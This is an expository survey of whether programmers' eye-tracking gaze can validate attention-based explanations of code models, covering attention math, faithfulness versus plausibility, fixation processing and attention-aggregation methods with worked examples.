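# Programmers' eye movements as a check on attention-based explanations of code models

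## What is compared: a programmer's gaze and a model's attention

Neural models of source code can flag security holes, propose repairs and answer questions about a program, but they rarely come with a usable account of how they reached an output. One common substitute is the attention map, a picture of the code in which darker shading marks the pieces with larger weights in the model's internal computation. Researchers have compared these maps with records of where programmers look when they work on the same code. Some want to build models that resemble programmers more closely. Others use the comparison to check the map itself, which is harder to justify.

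*AIBugHunter* (2023), by Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, describes a Visual Studio Code extension of the same name that uses a model's attention to show programmers where their code may be vulnerable. The extension passes each C or C++ function to a model named LineVul, which classifies the function as vulnerable or safe. It then totals the model's attention weights for each line, ranks the lines, and underlines the one most likely to be vulnerable. Of 21 practitioners surveyed about the tool, 90% said they would consider adopting it. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) applies the same idea to large language models, on the hypothesis that vulnerable lines receive higher attention weights.

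Suppose a colleague wants to know why the model classified the function as vulnerable and doubts the underline. Someone replies that experienced reviewers look at that line too. An eye tracker can help measure how closely the model's attention matches reviewers' gaze, but does a close match show what the model's output depended on?

### Attention weights

Before a model processes code, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, operators, or fragments of long identifiers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that nearly all current code models use. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens.

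Attention weights set the proportions. From each token's vector the model computes three more, using matrices it learned in training: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token $j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

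$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

$\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of the values, and the matrix form for all tokens is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$. When researchers say that token $i$ "attends to" token $j$, they mean only that $\alpha_{ij}$ is large. Models that generate text from left to right set the weights on later tokens to zero.

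Each layer has several heads, which carry out this computation in parallel with different learned matrices. LineVul is built on CodeBERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A function of 500 tokens therefore yields 144 tables of 250,000 weights, or 36 million weights in total. Someone has to choose a rule for condensing these into one value per line.

People read these weights as reasons partly because they are positive and sum to one, which makes them look like shares of a total, and partly because the word "attention" suggests that they show what matters to the model. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that their design could have the "side benefit" of more interpretable models. *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for studying the weights: attention is the fundamental component of the transformer, so its weights should carry information about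 the decision process, and extracting them takes almost no extra computation because the model computes them anyway. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) goes further and treats attention as "a direct explanation" of a prediction.

That last step is too quick, because a weight fixes only how much of one value vector enters the output of one head in one layer. The effect on the final answer also depends on what the vector contains and how later layers use it. Researchers have disputed since 2019 how much the weights explain. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) sensibly advise treating built-in interpretability as a claim to be tested like any other.

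The basic unit of human gaze data is the fixation, a period of a few tenths of a second when the eye stays nearly still before jumping to another spot. *EyeTrans* (2024), which feeds gaze data into a code-summarizing model, states that most visual processing happens during fixations. Eye-tracking studies therefore use the number or total duration of fixations on each piece of code as a stand-in for mental attention.

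### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. A highlight on code is faithful to the extent that the output depended on the highlighted code.

*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) describes a C function that copies a name into memory with `strcpy`, which does not check lengths, so a long name can overflow the space. A CodeBERT detector correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but its attention map gave high values to other lines, including a call to `memcpy`, a different copying routine. Pintore and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible, since its 10,018 vulnerable functions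 contain `memcpy` 766 times and only 36 of them contain `strcpy`.

Suppose they are right, and the verdict would flip if someone took out the `memcpy` call. A highlight on `memcpy` is then faithful, though a security reviewer will find it baffling. A highlight on `strcpy` would satisfy the reviewer and misdescribe the model. (The dependence itself remains a conjecture, since the evidence for it consists of the map and the word counts.)

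Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the map. Human ratings and comparisons with human labels of the "right" evidence both measure plausibility. Gaze is somewhat different because the programmer never sees or judges the map. But it still depends on the programmer's sense of what matters in the code, so a match with gaze seems much more like plausibility than faithfulness.

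The confusion can lead users to misplace their trust in a model. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe users who trust a model more or less depending on whether its highlight fits what they already believed. A plausible but unfaithful underline in a code editor would raise a programmer's trust in the same way.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any map this compact loses information about the computation behind it, so it can't be strictly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and set of inputs.

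### Gaze, attention and reliance

Three quantities are in play, each with one value per piece of code.

The gaze map, G, records how much a programmer looked at each piece. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (Su and McMillan, 2026) uses a typical version, which divides the gaze time on a word by the gaze time on all the code. The attention map, A, is a condensed form of the model's attention weights. Reliance, R, is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters a piece. If deleting the `memcpy` line lowered the detector's probability of "vulnerable" from 0.95 to 0.30, the reliance on that line would be 0.65.

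Comparing programmers' gaze with attention maps measures how closely the two agree. Testing whether the maps are faithful requires a different comparison, between the code they highlight and the code the model depends on. Researchers can also test whether the model depends on the code that programmers look at, and they can do this without extracting attention weights.

G contains no information about the model. If engineers retrained the detector so that its verdicts depended on different tokens, the programmers' gaze records would stay the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it. A gaze comparison alone counts against the wrong explanations. Reviewers who know C would presumably dwell on `strcpy`, so the faithful map of that function would score lower than the unfaithful one. Inferring A–R from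 G–A requires some independent knowledge of G–R.

R also has weaknesses. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes validating these proxies as still an open problem because their results can vary across tasks and models. Giving each token its own value also assumes that tokens contribute independently, which is often untrue in code. If a function checks a length twice, deleting either check alone may have no effect, while deleting both has a large effect.

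A model's attention can also be compared with the actual location of a bug, rather than with a programmer's gaze. Pintore and colleagues measured the overlap between LineVul's attention map and the lines known to be vulnerable, and found 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model scored 0.91 on F1, a standard measure of classification accuracy. The overlap score falls sharply when harmless lines get even moderate attention. A map that gave the one vulnerable line its top value of 1 and nine harmless lines 0.5 each would score only 0.18. Pintore and colleagues take the low scores to mean that harmless lines drive the predictions, but this follows only if the maps show which lines the model relies on. Two attribution methods that do not read attention weights directly gave similarly low scores, which lends their interpretation some support.

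### A square-root function with a bug

A small program makes the three quantities easier to picture. It comes from a collection of 40 short programs, each in Python and Java and each with a bug on a single line, which Lin, Koppel and colleagues describe in *QuixBugs*. The programs began as a contest in which people had one minute to find the fix. One of the 40 computes square roots, and Pradel and Paltenghi print it in *Thinking Like a Developer?*, a set of slides. The Java version takes a number `x` and a tolerance `epsilon`, and begins by setting a guess, `approx`, to half of `x`. A loop then improves the guess, and the bug sits in the line that opens the loop:

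```java
while (Math.abs(x - approx) > epsilon) {
```

The single line inside the loop replaces the guess with the average of `approx` and `x / approx`. Once the loop ends, the function returns the guess.

The loop is supposed to stop when the error is no larger than `epsilon`. It should test `Math.abs(x - approx * approx)`, because the square of the guess should be close to `x`. Instead, it compares `x` with the guess itself. For `x = 4`, the first guess of 2 is already correct, but the difference between 4 and 2 stays at 2, so the loop never ends if `epsilon` is small. For `x = 1`, the function works only because 1 is its own square root.

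A programmer's map of this function would probably be darkest on `x - approx`. It should also be fairly dark on the line below, where a reader can tell from the update formula that `approx` is approaching the root of `x`. Braces and the word `public` would be pale. Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023), in *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, recorded 27 developers working on 16 QuixBugs programs, including this one. Instead of an eye tracker, the study used an editor that blurs all code except near the cursor. On average, the developers spent 36.8% of their viewing time on the buggy line, and they spent more than an even share on identifiers and operators.

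Huber and colleagues also extracted attention maps from two repair models of the time. SequenceR placed 67.1% of its attention on the buggy line and Recoder 12.7%, again averaged over the programs. If the square-root function is typical, SequenceR's map of it would show a dark band across the buggy `while` line, and Recoder's attention would be spread mostly over the rest of the function. Neither model gave operators much weight. The researchers gave both the developers and the models the location of the buggy line, so high attention there does not show that a model found the bug. At least one developer repaired the square-root function, but neither model did.

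### Measuring agreement

Gaze times and attention weights have no common scale, so studies usually compare the order in which two maps rank the tokens. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, does this. It runs from −1, for opposite orders, through 0 to +1, for identical orders. With $n$ tokens, no ties, and $d$ for the difference between a token's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

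The table lists six tokens from the `while` line. All values are invented. G is seconds of gaze, A is a condensed attention weight, and R is how much the probability of the model's proposed repair drops when a neutral placeholder replaces the token. Ranks are in parentheses.

| Token | G | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| `approx` | 3.0 (1) | 0.28 (1) | 0.12 (3) |
| `-` | 2.2 (2) | 0.05 (5) | 0.30 (1) |
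| `x` | 1.8 (3) | 0.16 (3) | 0.05 (5) |
| `epsilon` | 1.2 (4) | 0.10 (4) | 0.08 (4) |
| `abs` | 1.0 (5) | 0.20 (2) | 0.02 (6) |
| `>` | 0.8 (6) | 0.04 (6) | 0.20 (2) |

Four tokens have the same rank in G and A. The ranks of the minus sign and `abs` each differ by three, so the squared differences sum to 9 + 9 = 18, and $\rho = 1 - 108/210 = 0.49$. Both differences lower $\rho$ equally, although a person repairing this line would care far more about the minus sign.

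For A and R, the squared differences sum to 56, which gives $\rho = 1 - 336/210 = -0.60$. This hypothetical attention map agrees moderately well with the programmer, but it tends to rank the tokens in the opposite order from how much the model relied on them. G and R correlate at 0.26.

These numbers are not unusual. Spearman's coefficient is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks, so two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only when their squares add up to more than one. With G–A at 0.49, G–R would have to exceed 0.87 to guarantee that A–R is positive.

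## Turning eye movements into a weight for each piece of code

In the invented table, the minus sign in the `while` line received 2.2 seconds of gaze. Researchers have to derive such times from an eye tracker's stream of estimated positions on the screen. They turn it into a gaze map in several steps, most of which add some error.

### From gaze samples to fixations

Most research trackers shine infrared light at the eye and work out the direction of gaze from where the cornea reflects the light, relative to the center of the pupil. Because eyes differ, a session starts with calibration, in which the participant looks at a series of known points on the screen, typically 5, 9 or 13, and the software fits a mapping from eye position to screen position. *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Al Madi et al., 2025) explains that accuracy is highest near these points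 and declines during a session as the participant moves or the lighting changes. This drift can shift the recorded gaze from one line of code to the next.

Researchers state an eye tracker's accuracy in degrees of visual angle, the angle at the eye between the true and the recorded position. The tracker in *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026), a study of novice programmers, had an error of 0.7 degrees, or 0.6 of a line of code, even though the researchers had spaced the lines widely to allow for error. An error of more than half a line is enough to assign a look at the middle of one line to the line above or below.

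Half an hour of recording at 60 samples per second yields more than 100,000 eye positions, which a filter groups into fixations. Dispersion filters find successive samples that stay within a small area for a minimum time, while velocity filters find periods when the eye moves more slowly than some threshold. The settings vary a great deal. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* required the gaze to stay within about half a degree for at least 200 milliseconds, and *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) required at least 100 milliseconds. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026), a study of TypeScript code, used 10 milliseconds and 125 pixels, about five times the font size. Its tracker took a sample every 8.3 milliseconds, so the minimum time was barely longer than the gap between two samples. A 150-millisecond glance at an operator could count as a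 fixation in the Java and TypeScript studies, but not in the Python one.

Dörzapf, Peitek and colleagues found in *Data Analysis Tools Affect Outcomes of Eye-Tracking Studies* that analysis tools differ in their algorithms and preset parameters, and that for some tools these are undisclosed. Readers of a paper therefore cannot always tell which settings produced its results.

### From pixels to tokens

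An eye tracker records each fixation as a time, a duration and a pair of pixel coordinates. The same pixel can show different lines as the code scrolls, so Paltenghi and colleagues used a Visual Studio Code plugin that logged the visible text and the number of the first visible line. They also fixed the size of the code area, used a fixed-width font, and prevented the editor from scrolling to a position partway through a line, so that a simple grid could convert pixels into rows and columns. If the first visible line is 41 and a fixation falls in the sixth row, the programmer was looking at line 46.

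Editing makes this harder because tokens move or disappear. *gazel* (2021) reconstructs a snapshot of the file for each period between edits and matches the gaze to the version on screen at the time. More recent tools can match gaze points to positions in the code as they arrive. *GazeCopilot* (2025) uses a plugin called CodeGRITS to assign each point to a file, line and column.

Some researchers then match gaze with the grammar of the code. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) used a parser to turn each Java method into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and counted fixations on the tree's tokens, leaving out brackets and semicolons. A language model splits the text differently, so a comparison needs another conversion. For example, a model may split the name `BFSdistance` into `BFS` and `distance`. In *EyeLayer*, Zhang,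 Zhang and colleagues (2026) map tree nodes to model tokens with over 98% accuracy. That figure covers only the matching of text with text, and it is much less certain that the programmer was looking at that token.

*Automated Fixation Error Correction to Support Eye Tracking Studies on Source Code* (2025) shows how uncertain it is to match fixations to tokens. Pairs of reviewers went through 12,605 fixations on Java code and marked the token each one most likely belonged to, using the fixations before and after it as context. Without correction, only 32% of the fixations lay on the token the reviewers chose. Moving each fixation to the nearest token raised the figure to 66%, and a purpose-built algorithm, srcGaze, reached 72%. An earlier method by Palmer and Sharif matched manual corrections about 90% of the time for lines but only 59% for tokens. The reviewers couldn't know which token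 the programmer was actually looking at, so these figures measure agreement with an informed guess.

The correction can also build in an assumption about what people look at. In its optimized setting, srcGaze shortens the distance to a variable name in an expression by 30% and the distance to an operator by 15%. Suppose a fixation lands 10 pixels from `approx` and 9 pixels from the minus sign. The adjusted distances are 7 and 7.65, so srcGaze assigns the fixation to `approx`. These reductions reflect which tokens the reviewers had favored, so they may well be right on average. But a map corrected this way is weak evidence that programmers look at names more than operators.

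### How far one fixation spreads

Paltenghi and colleagues assigned each fixation to a block of characters rather than a single one, because their tracker was accurate to between 0.5 and 1 degree and people see more than one character at a time. They used a region of 5 degrees, which includes the area of sharp vision and some of its surroundings, and calculated that it covers 7.16 characters and 2.92 lines at a viewing distance of 30 centimeters. After rounding, they extended the block four characters to either side of the fixation and one line above and below, making it nine characters wide and three high. Each of the 27 characters receives the fixation's full duration.

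On these figures, an error of 1 degree amounts to 1.4 characters or 0.6 of a line. Thirty centimeters is close for desktop work, though. A participant who sat at 50 centimeters would have an error of up to 2.4 characters and almost a full line, so the block is a sensible precaution. It does, however, limit what the map can show. Here is the line from the square-root function again:

```java
while (Math.abs(x - approx) > epsilon) {
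```

The minus sign is two columns to the right of `x`. A fixation on the minus sign adds the same time to `x`, the opening parenthesis, the last letter of `abs` and the first three letters of `approx`, as well as to whatever is in the same nine columns on the lines above and below. Each character receives time from fixations in nine columns, and `x` and the minus sign have seven of those columns in common, so their totals will be nearly equal whichever one the programmer looked at. The minus sign could be among the darkest characters on the map even if the programmer never fixated on it.

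A map like this can support a claim about which region of a function programmers studied, but not a claim that they studied an operator and a model did not. The blur also tends to raise agreement, since two people who fixate neighboring tokens get similar maps.

Converting such a map from characters to tokens favors long tokens. In a separate analysis of which token a developer looks at next, Paltenghi and colleagues counted a token as seen if any of its characters fell inside the block. A one-character operator can therefore count as seen from fixations in nine columns of its line, while the seven-character `epsilon` can count as seen from fixations in fifteen.

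### Durations, counts and shares

The last step adds up the duration or the number of the fixations on each token. Su and McMillan turn the duration into a share called "percent total gaze time", which they credit to Rodeghero and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{ptgt}(r) = \frac{G_r}{G_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $G$ is gaze time and $r$ is a region of the code, usually a word. If the programmer in the invented example spent 25 seconds on the function, the 3.0 seconds on `approx` give it a share of 0.12. Dividing by the total doesn't change the ranking of tokens within one map, so it doesn't affect Spearman's $\rho$ for a single function. It matters when researchers pool words from several readers or functions, because slow readers would otherwise contribute the largest values.

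Su and McMillan also describe the measure as independent of region size, which seems wrong. A long name gets more gaze than a short one, and dividing both by the same total preserves the difference. *Automated Fixation Error Correction* cites two studies by Busjahn and colleagues that show how much length matters. In the earlier one, identifiers took 53% of all viewing time. In the later one, which adjusted for token length, every category had between 20% and 26% except separators such as brackets and commas, which had 8%. Much of programmers' apparent preference for identifiers may reflect how long identifiers are.

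Counts and durations usually give similar but not identical maps. Li and colleagues computed both from the same eye movements and found a mean rank correlation of 0.88. The choice of measure alone can therefore cause some of the disagreement between a gaze map and an attention map.

### What a long look means

Interpreting G as a record of what programmers found relevant requires the eye-mind assumption, which says that the duration of a fixation reflects the time the mind needs to process what the eye is looking at. The psychologists Just and Carpenter formulated it for reading, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as the theoretical basis for using gaze in code models. It is a reasonable starting point, but it fails in at least three ways.

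A programmer's mind can wander while their eyes stay on the code. Grabinger and colleagues suggest asking participants to think aloud, which can reveal such moments. People also take in code that they never fixate. Sharp vision covers an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, but readers pick up coarser information from further out, and how far depends on the difficulty of the text and their skill. Indentation and closing braces are easy to register this way, so a programmer may have noticed a token that appears pale on a gaze map.

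The most serious problem for a comparison with models is that people look longer at what they find difficult. Li and colleagues describe fixation counts and durations as indicators of cognitive load, then use them to identify the code that people focus on. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* likewise interprets more fixations as a sign of both longer processing and greater attention. But the most difficult code is not always the most important. A programmer repairing the square-root function might puzzle over the averaging formula for ten seconds because the arithmetic is unfamiliar, but need only half a second to see that `x - approx` is wrong.

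Short looks are ambiguous too. Keywords and operators each drew under 4% of the fixations in the srcGaze sample, and the researchers suggest that these tokens may not matter for the task or that programmers may know them too well to need a long look. If familiarity is the reason, a token can be essential and still get little weight from gaze. A model also need not have trouble with the same tokens as a person, which is another reason a faithful map of the model's attention may differ from gaze.

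### Unblurring interfaces

Huber and colleagues chose an unblurring interface because it needs no special equipment and works remotely. Their editor shows the token at the cursor and three tokens on each side, never more than one line at a time, and blurs everything again after three seconds of inactivity. A token's value is the share of the session during which it was legible.

In a test of the editor, ten people each answered ten questions about pieces of Java code averaging 47 lines. Each question required looking steadily at a small area, usually about two lines long, that the researchers had identified in advance. One question, for example, asked for the number of brackets in a particular text pattern. On average, 69.3% of the recorded attention fell on the relevant area, compared with the roughly 4% expected from an even spread, so the editor clearly registers sustained looking. However,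 the questions were designed to produce sustained looking. The test gives little evidence about how well the editor captures the skimming and comparing that someone might do while repairing a bug, and even less about the values of single tokens within a line.

The seven-token window introduces its own bias into the weights of individual tokens. The `while` line has 14 tokens. If the cursor rested equally long on each of them, the minus sign would be legible half the time, because seven of the 14 cursor positions reveal it. The word `while`, at the start of the line, would be legible only 29% of the time. Operators tend to benefit because they stand between other tokens. This may explain part of the extra time that developers in this study seemed to give them. Huber and colleagues simulated smaller windows by crediting only some of the visible tokens. Their main correlations hardly changed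 until they reduced the window to a single token.

Paltenghi and colleagues object that blurring forces people into unnatural interactions and may change how they explore code. Huber and colleagues, who include Paltenghi, concede that their editor may make debugging harder than it needs to be. An older study compared an eye tracker with the Restricted Focus Viewer, which blurs the screen except for a small region that the user moves with a mouse. Eighteen programmers each spent ten minutes on each of three Java programs. The blurring affected neither their debugging performance nor how they divided their time among areas of the screen, but it did change the dynamics of their behavior. This evidence therefore supports using unblurring to map total time more than to study reading order.

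### Whose gaze

Using gaze as a standard for models implies that the programmers whose gaze was recorded are skilled. According to Grabinger and colleagues, eye-tracking studies typically class undergraduates as novices, and professional developers or graduate students with extensive programming knowledge as experts. People labeled experts in one study may be labeled students in another. In *GazePrinter* (2026), which shows novices where experts looked, the five experts were computer science researchers who specialized in Java compilers or software development.

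Paltenghi and colleagues recruited 25 people at a large software company, from interns to senior engineers. Their table of professional experience lists 24 of them, 15 with two years or less. Huber and colleagues' participants seem more experienced, since 16 of the 27 had at least five years, but those years include programming of any kind, so the two samples are hard to compare.

Years of experience may be the wrong measure. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, Peitek, Bergum and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 programmers and compared their efficacy (speed and correctness) with several measures of experience. They recommend that future studies consider grouping people by efficacy instead of by simple measures of experience.

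When comparing programmers with models, the easiest way to follow this advice is to check whether each participant solved the task. Li and colleagues removed the data for five code summaries whose writers had not understood the code. Paltenghi and colleagues kept wrong answers in their main comparison, although about three in ten of the developers' answers were entirely wrong. High agreement with the attention maps from those wrong answers would not be a good reason to favor a model.

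### How well one reader predicts another

Even competent programmers differ. In Huber and colleagues' study, the maps of two developers working on the same bug correlated at 0.56 on average. Researchers often use this kind of agreement between people as a benchmark for models, but it is not an upper limit.

Suppose each reader's map $G_i$ is the sum of a pattern $T$ that all readers share and a deviation $E_i$ that is peculiar to that reader and includes tracker error. If the deviations are unrelated to $T$ and to each other, and equally large for everyone, then

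$$\mathrm{corr}(G_1, G_2) = \frac{\mathrm{var}(T)}{\mathrm{var}(T) + \mathrm{var}(E)} = r, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(T, G_1) = \sqrt{r}$$

With $r = 0.56$, a perfect predictor of the shared pattern would correlate with a single reader at $\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.75. It does better than another person because it has no deviations of its own, whereas a comparison of two people includes two sets. The average map of five other developers would already reach about 0.70. (For rank correlations the formula is an approximation. Huber and colleagues also discarded pairs of maps whose correlation was not statistically significant, so 0.56 is probably too high, and the limit with it.)

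Su and McMillan, for example, trained a model to predict gaze and compared its predictions with programmers' gaze in three sets of recordings. All values in the table are Spearman correlations, and the ceiling is the square root of the human-human value.

| Recordings | Human-human | Ceiling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (Java, writing summaries) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Smith (C, finding bugs) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
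| Rodeghero (Java, writing summaries) | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The model exceeds human-human agreement each time but stays well below the ceiling. Su and McMillan rightly deny that this makes it "more human" than the programmers, since it estimates an overall pattern while each person adds individual variation. The same caution applies to Paltenghi and colleagues' finding that a method based on attention weights predicted a developer's next line slightly better than another developer's record did. The shared pattern $T$ also includes anything that affects readers' eye movements in the same way, such as file layout or name length, and a model can match those effects without processing the code as a programmer does.

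## Turning a model's attention weights into one map

Researchers build a gaze map by adding up the time programmers spend looking at each piece of code, though the details take many decisions. There is no equally simple way to turn attention weights into a map. A transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ heads that processes $n$ tokens produces $L \times H \times n \times n$ weights, but a comparison with gaze needs only $n$ values. The model uses each head's table of weights separately, so its design does not determine how to reduce them. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, found no consensus among researchers on how to do it.

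### Means, maxima and single layers

Paltenghi and colleagues define two simple extraction methods. One averages the weights over all layers and heads into a single table, then gives each token the average weight it receives from later tokens. The other takes the maximum over layers and heads instead, which keeps a strong weight even if it appears in only one head. They used the maximum when they compared models with developers.

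The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a token draws on three earlier tokens in a model with two heads:

| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The middle token ranks highest in the mean map and lowest in the maximum map, and Spearman's $\rho$ between the two maps is −1. If a programmer looked longest at the middle token and equally long at the others, their viewing times would have a $\rho$ of 1 with the mean map and −1 with the maximum map, although both maps come from the same weights.

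Averaging the weights across heads treats every head as equally important, including any that engineers could switch off without changing the output. If we take the maximum instead, a token counts as important when any single head gives it a large weight. In a model with hundreds of heads, most tokens probably get a large weight from at least one, so the maximum would hardly separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

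Researchers also have to choose which tokens' attention weights to count. Huber and colleagues averaged SequenceR's weights over the tokens of the fix it generated. A classifier such as LineVul generates no tokens, so its weights can't be averaged this way. For classifiers, *LEANCODE* (2025), which describes a method for shortening the code given to a model, recommends using the classification token's weights, because the model uses that token's vector to represent the whole input. An older method, DietCode, adds up the weights each token receives from all the others. A variable name that many tokens attend to can rank high by DietCode's total but low by the classification token's weights.

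For Recoder, Huber and colleagues used only the first self-attention layer, where each vector still represents an individual piece of the input. In later layers, the vector at the position of `approx` also contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on that position may not reflect the word `approx`. But the last layer is closer to the output, and some researchers prefer to combine all layers to include links between distant tokens. In Kou and colleagues' tests, moving from the first layer to the last raised one model's agreement with programmers and lowered another's.

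Some extraction methods use only a few heads. Su and McMillan average heads 10 to 16 in the last layer of a 24-layer model, citing earlier work in which attention in deeper layers was closer to human attention. That supports choosing a late layer, but not those particular heads. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their numbers are arbitrary labels, so head 16 is no deeper than head 1. The choice matters less for Su and McMillan because they later train the model's attention to match gaze.

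### Rollout and flow

Averaging over layers ignores how the layers connect. It also ignores the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output and so carries much of a token's earlier content forward regardless of the attention weights. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two methods that trace the weights from the last layer back to the input and account for the residual connection.

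Both start by averaging the heads in each layer into one table $W_l$ and mixing it in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each token keeping its own content. Attention rollout then multiplies the tables:

$$\hat{W}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{W}_L \hat{W}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{W}_1$$

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. It multiplies the weights along each path through the layers, then adds up the products for all paths that lead to an input token to get that token's total.

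Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and the method computes the largest total flow between the final token and each input token. Suppose the final token places weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two intermediate tokens. The first places 0.5 on input token *a* and 0.35 on *b*, and the second places nothing on *a* and 0.5 on *b*. Ignoring residual connections, rollout gives *a* 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and *b* 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.38. Flow gives *a* 0.50 and *b* 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, so *b* now ranks above *a*.

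Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should be singular. To estimate how much the model relied on each word, they replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the Spearman correlation between these changes and the classification token's attention map, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

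| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The same model's attention map can therefore track its reliance fairly well or not at all, depending on the extraction method. Rollout and flow clearly beat the raw weights of the last layer but barely beat those of the first. This supports Huber and colleagues' choice of layer, at least for a small model with a simple task. The advantage nearly vanished in a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with input gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. No method's correlation with the gradients exceeded 0.14.

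Both methods make strong simplifications. They give attention and the residual connection equal weight by convention, and neither models the other computations in a layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses terms such as "information flow" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for how the model's internal vectors change. Attention flow also requires a lot of computation, which Abnar and Zuidema estimate grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. For this reason, *AtMan* (2023), which presents a perturbation method, rules out flow for large language models. Both rollout and flow also need an adjustment for models that generate text from left to right, because early tokens can receive attention from more positions.

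### Weights and the vectors they multiply

An attention weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_j f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the token's vector after the head's learned transformations. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 gives one of length 0.4. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length, or norm, of the product, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$.

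Saad and Sharma (2023) applied this measure to CodeBERT in *Naturalness of Attention*, using 5,000 pieces each of Java and Python code. The markers at the start and end of the input had a higher average attention weight than any kind of code token, but they contributed less than identifiers when measured by norm.

Saad and Sharma also checked how often two tokens connected by a high value had the same parent in the code's syntax tree. In the second layer, the best head scored 83.4% with norms and 54.8% with weights. The fourth layer showed a similar gap, although weights did slightly better in the third and seventh. The comparison isn't quite even, because they counted values above 0.3 and rescaled the norms to between 0 and 1, which can change how many pairs pass the threshold. More importantly, closer agreement with syntax does not show that the norms are more faithful. A model can represent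 a function's syntax in detail and still base its verdict on a few words. Norms also ignore direction, so two large contributions both look important even if they cancel each other out.

### Copy attention

Some older models have a second kind of attention with a more direct effect on the output. *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code* (2016) describes a network that reads the body of a method and generates its name. About 35% of the word pieces in the names also appeared in the input, so the network can copy them. At each step it copies with probability $\lambda$ and generates a piece from its vocabulary otherwise. If it copies, it selects input piece $c_i$ with probability $\kappa_i$, the copy attention. The probability of producing a piece $w$ is then

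$$P(w) = (1 - \lambda)\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \lambda \sum_{i:\, c_i = w} \kappa_i$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\kappa_i = 0.5$, copying that piece contributes 0.4 to its output probability. A regular attention weight has no such fixed effect. Even so, copy attention shows only which piece the network would copy. The network computes $\kappa$ from the surrounding code, but the values do not show which parts of that code determined them.

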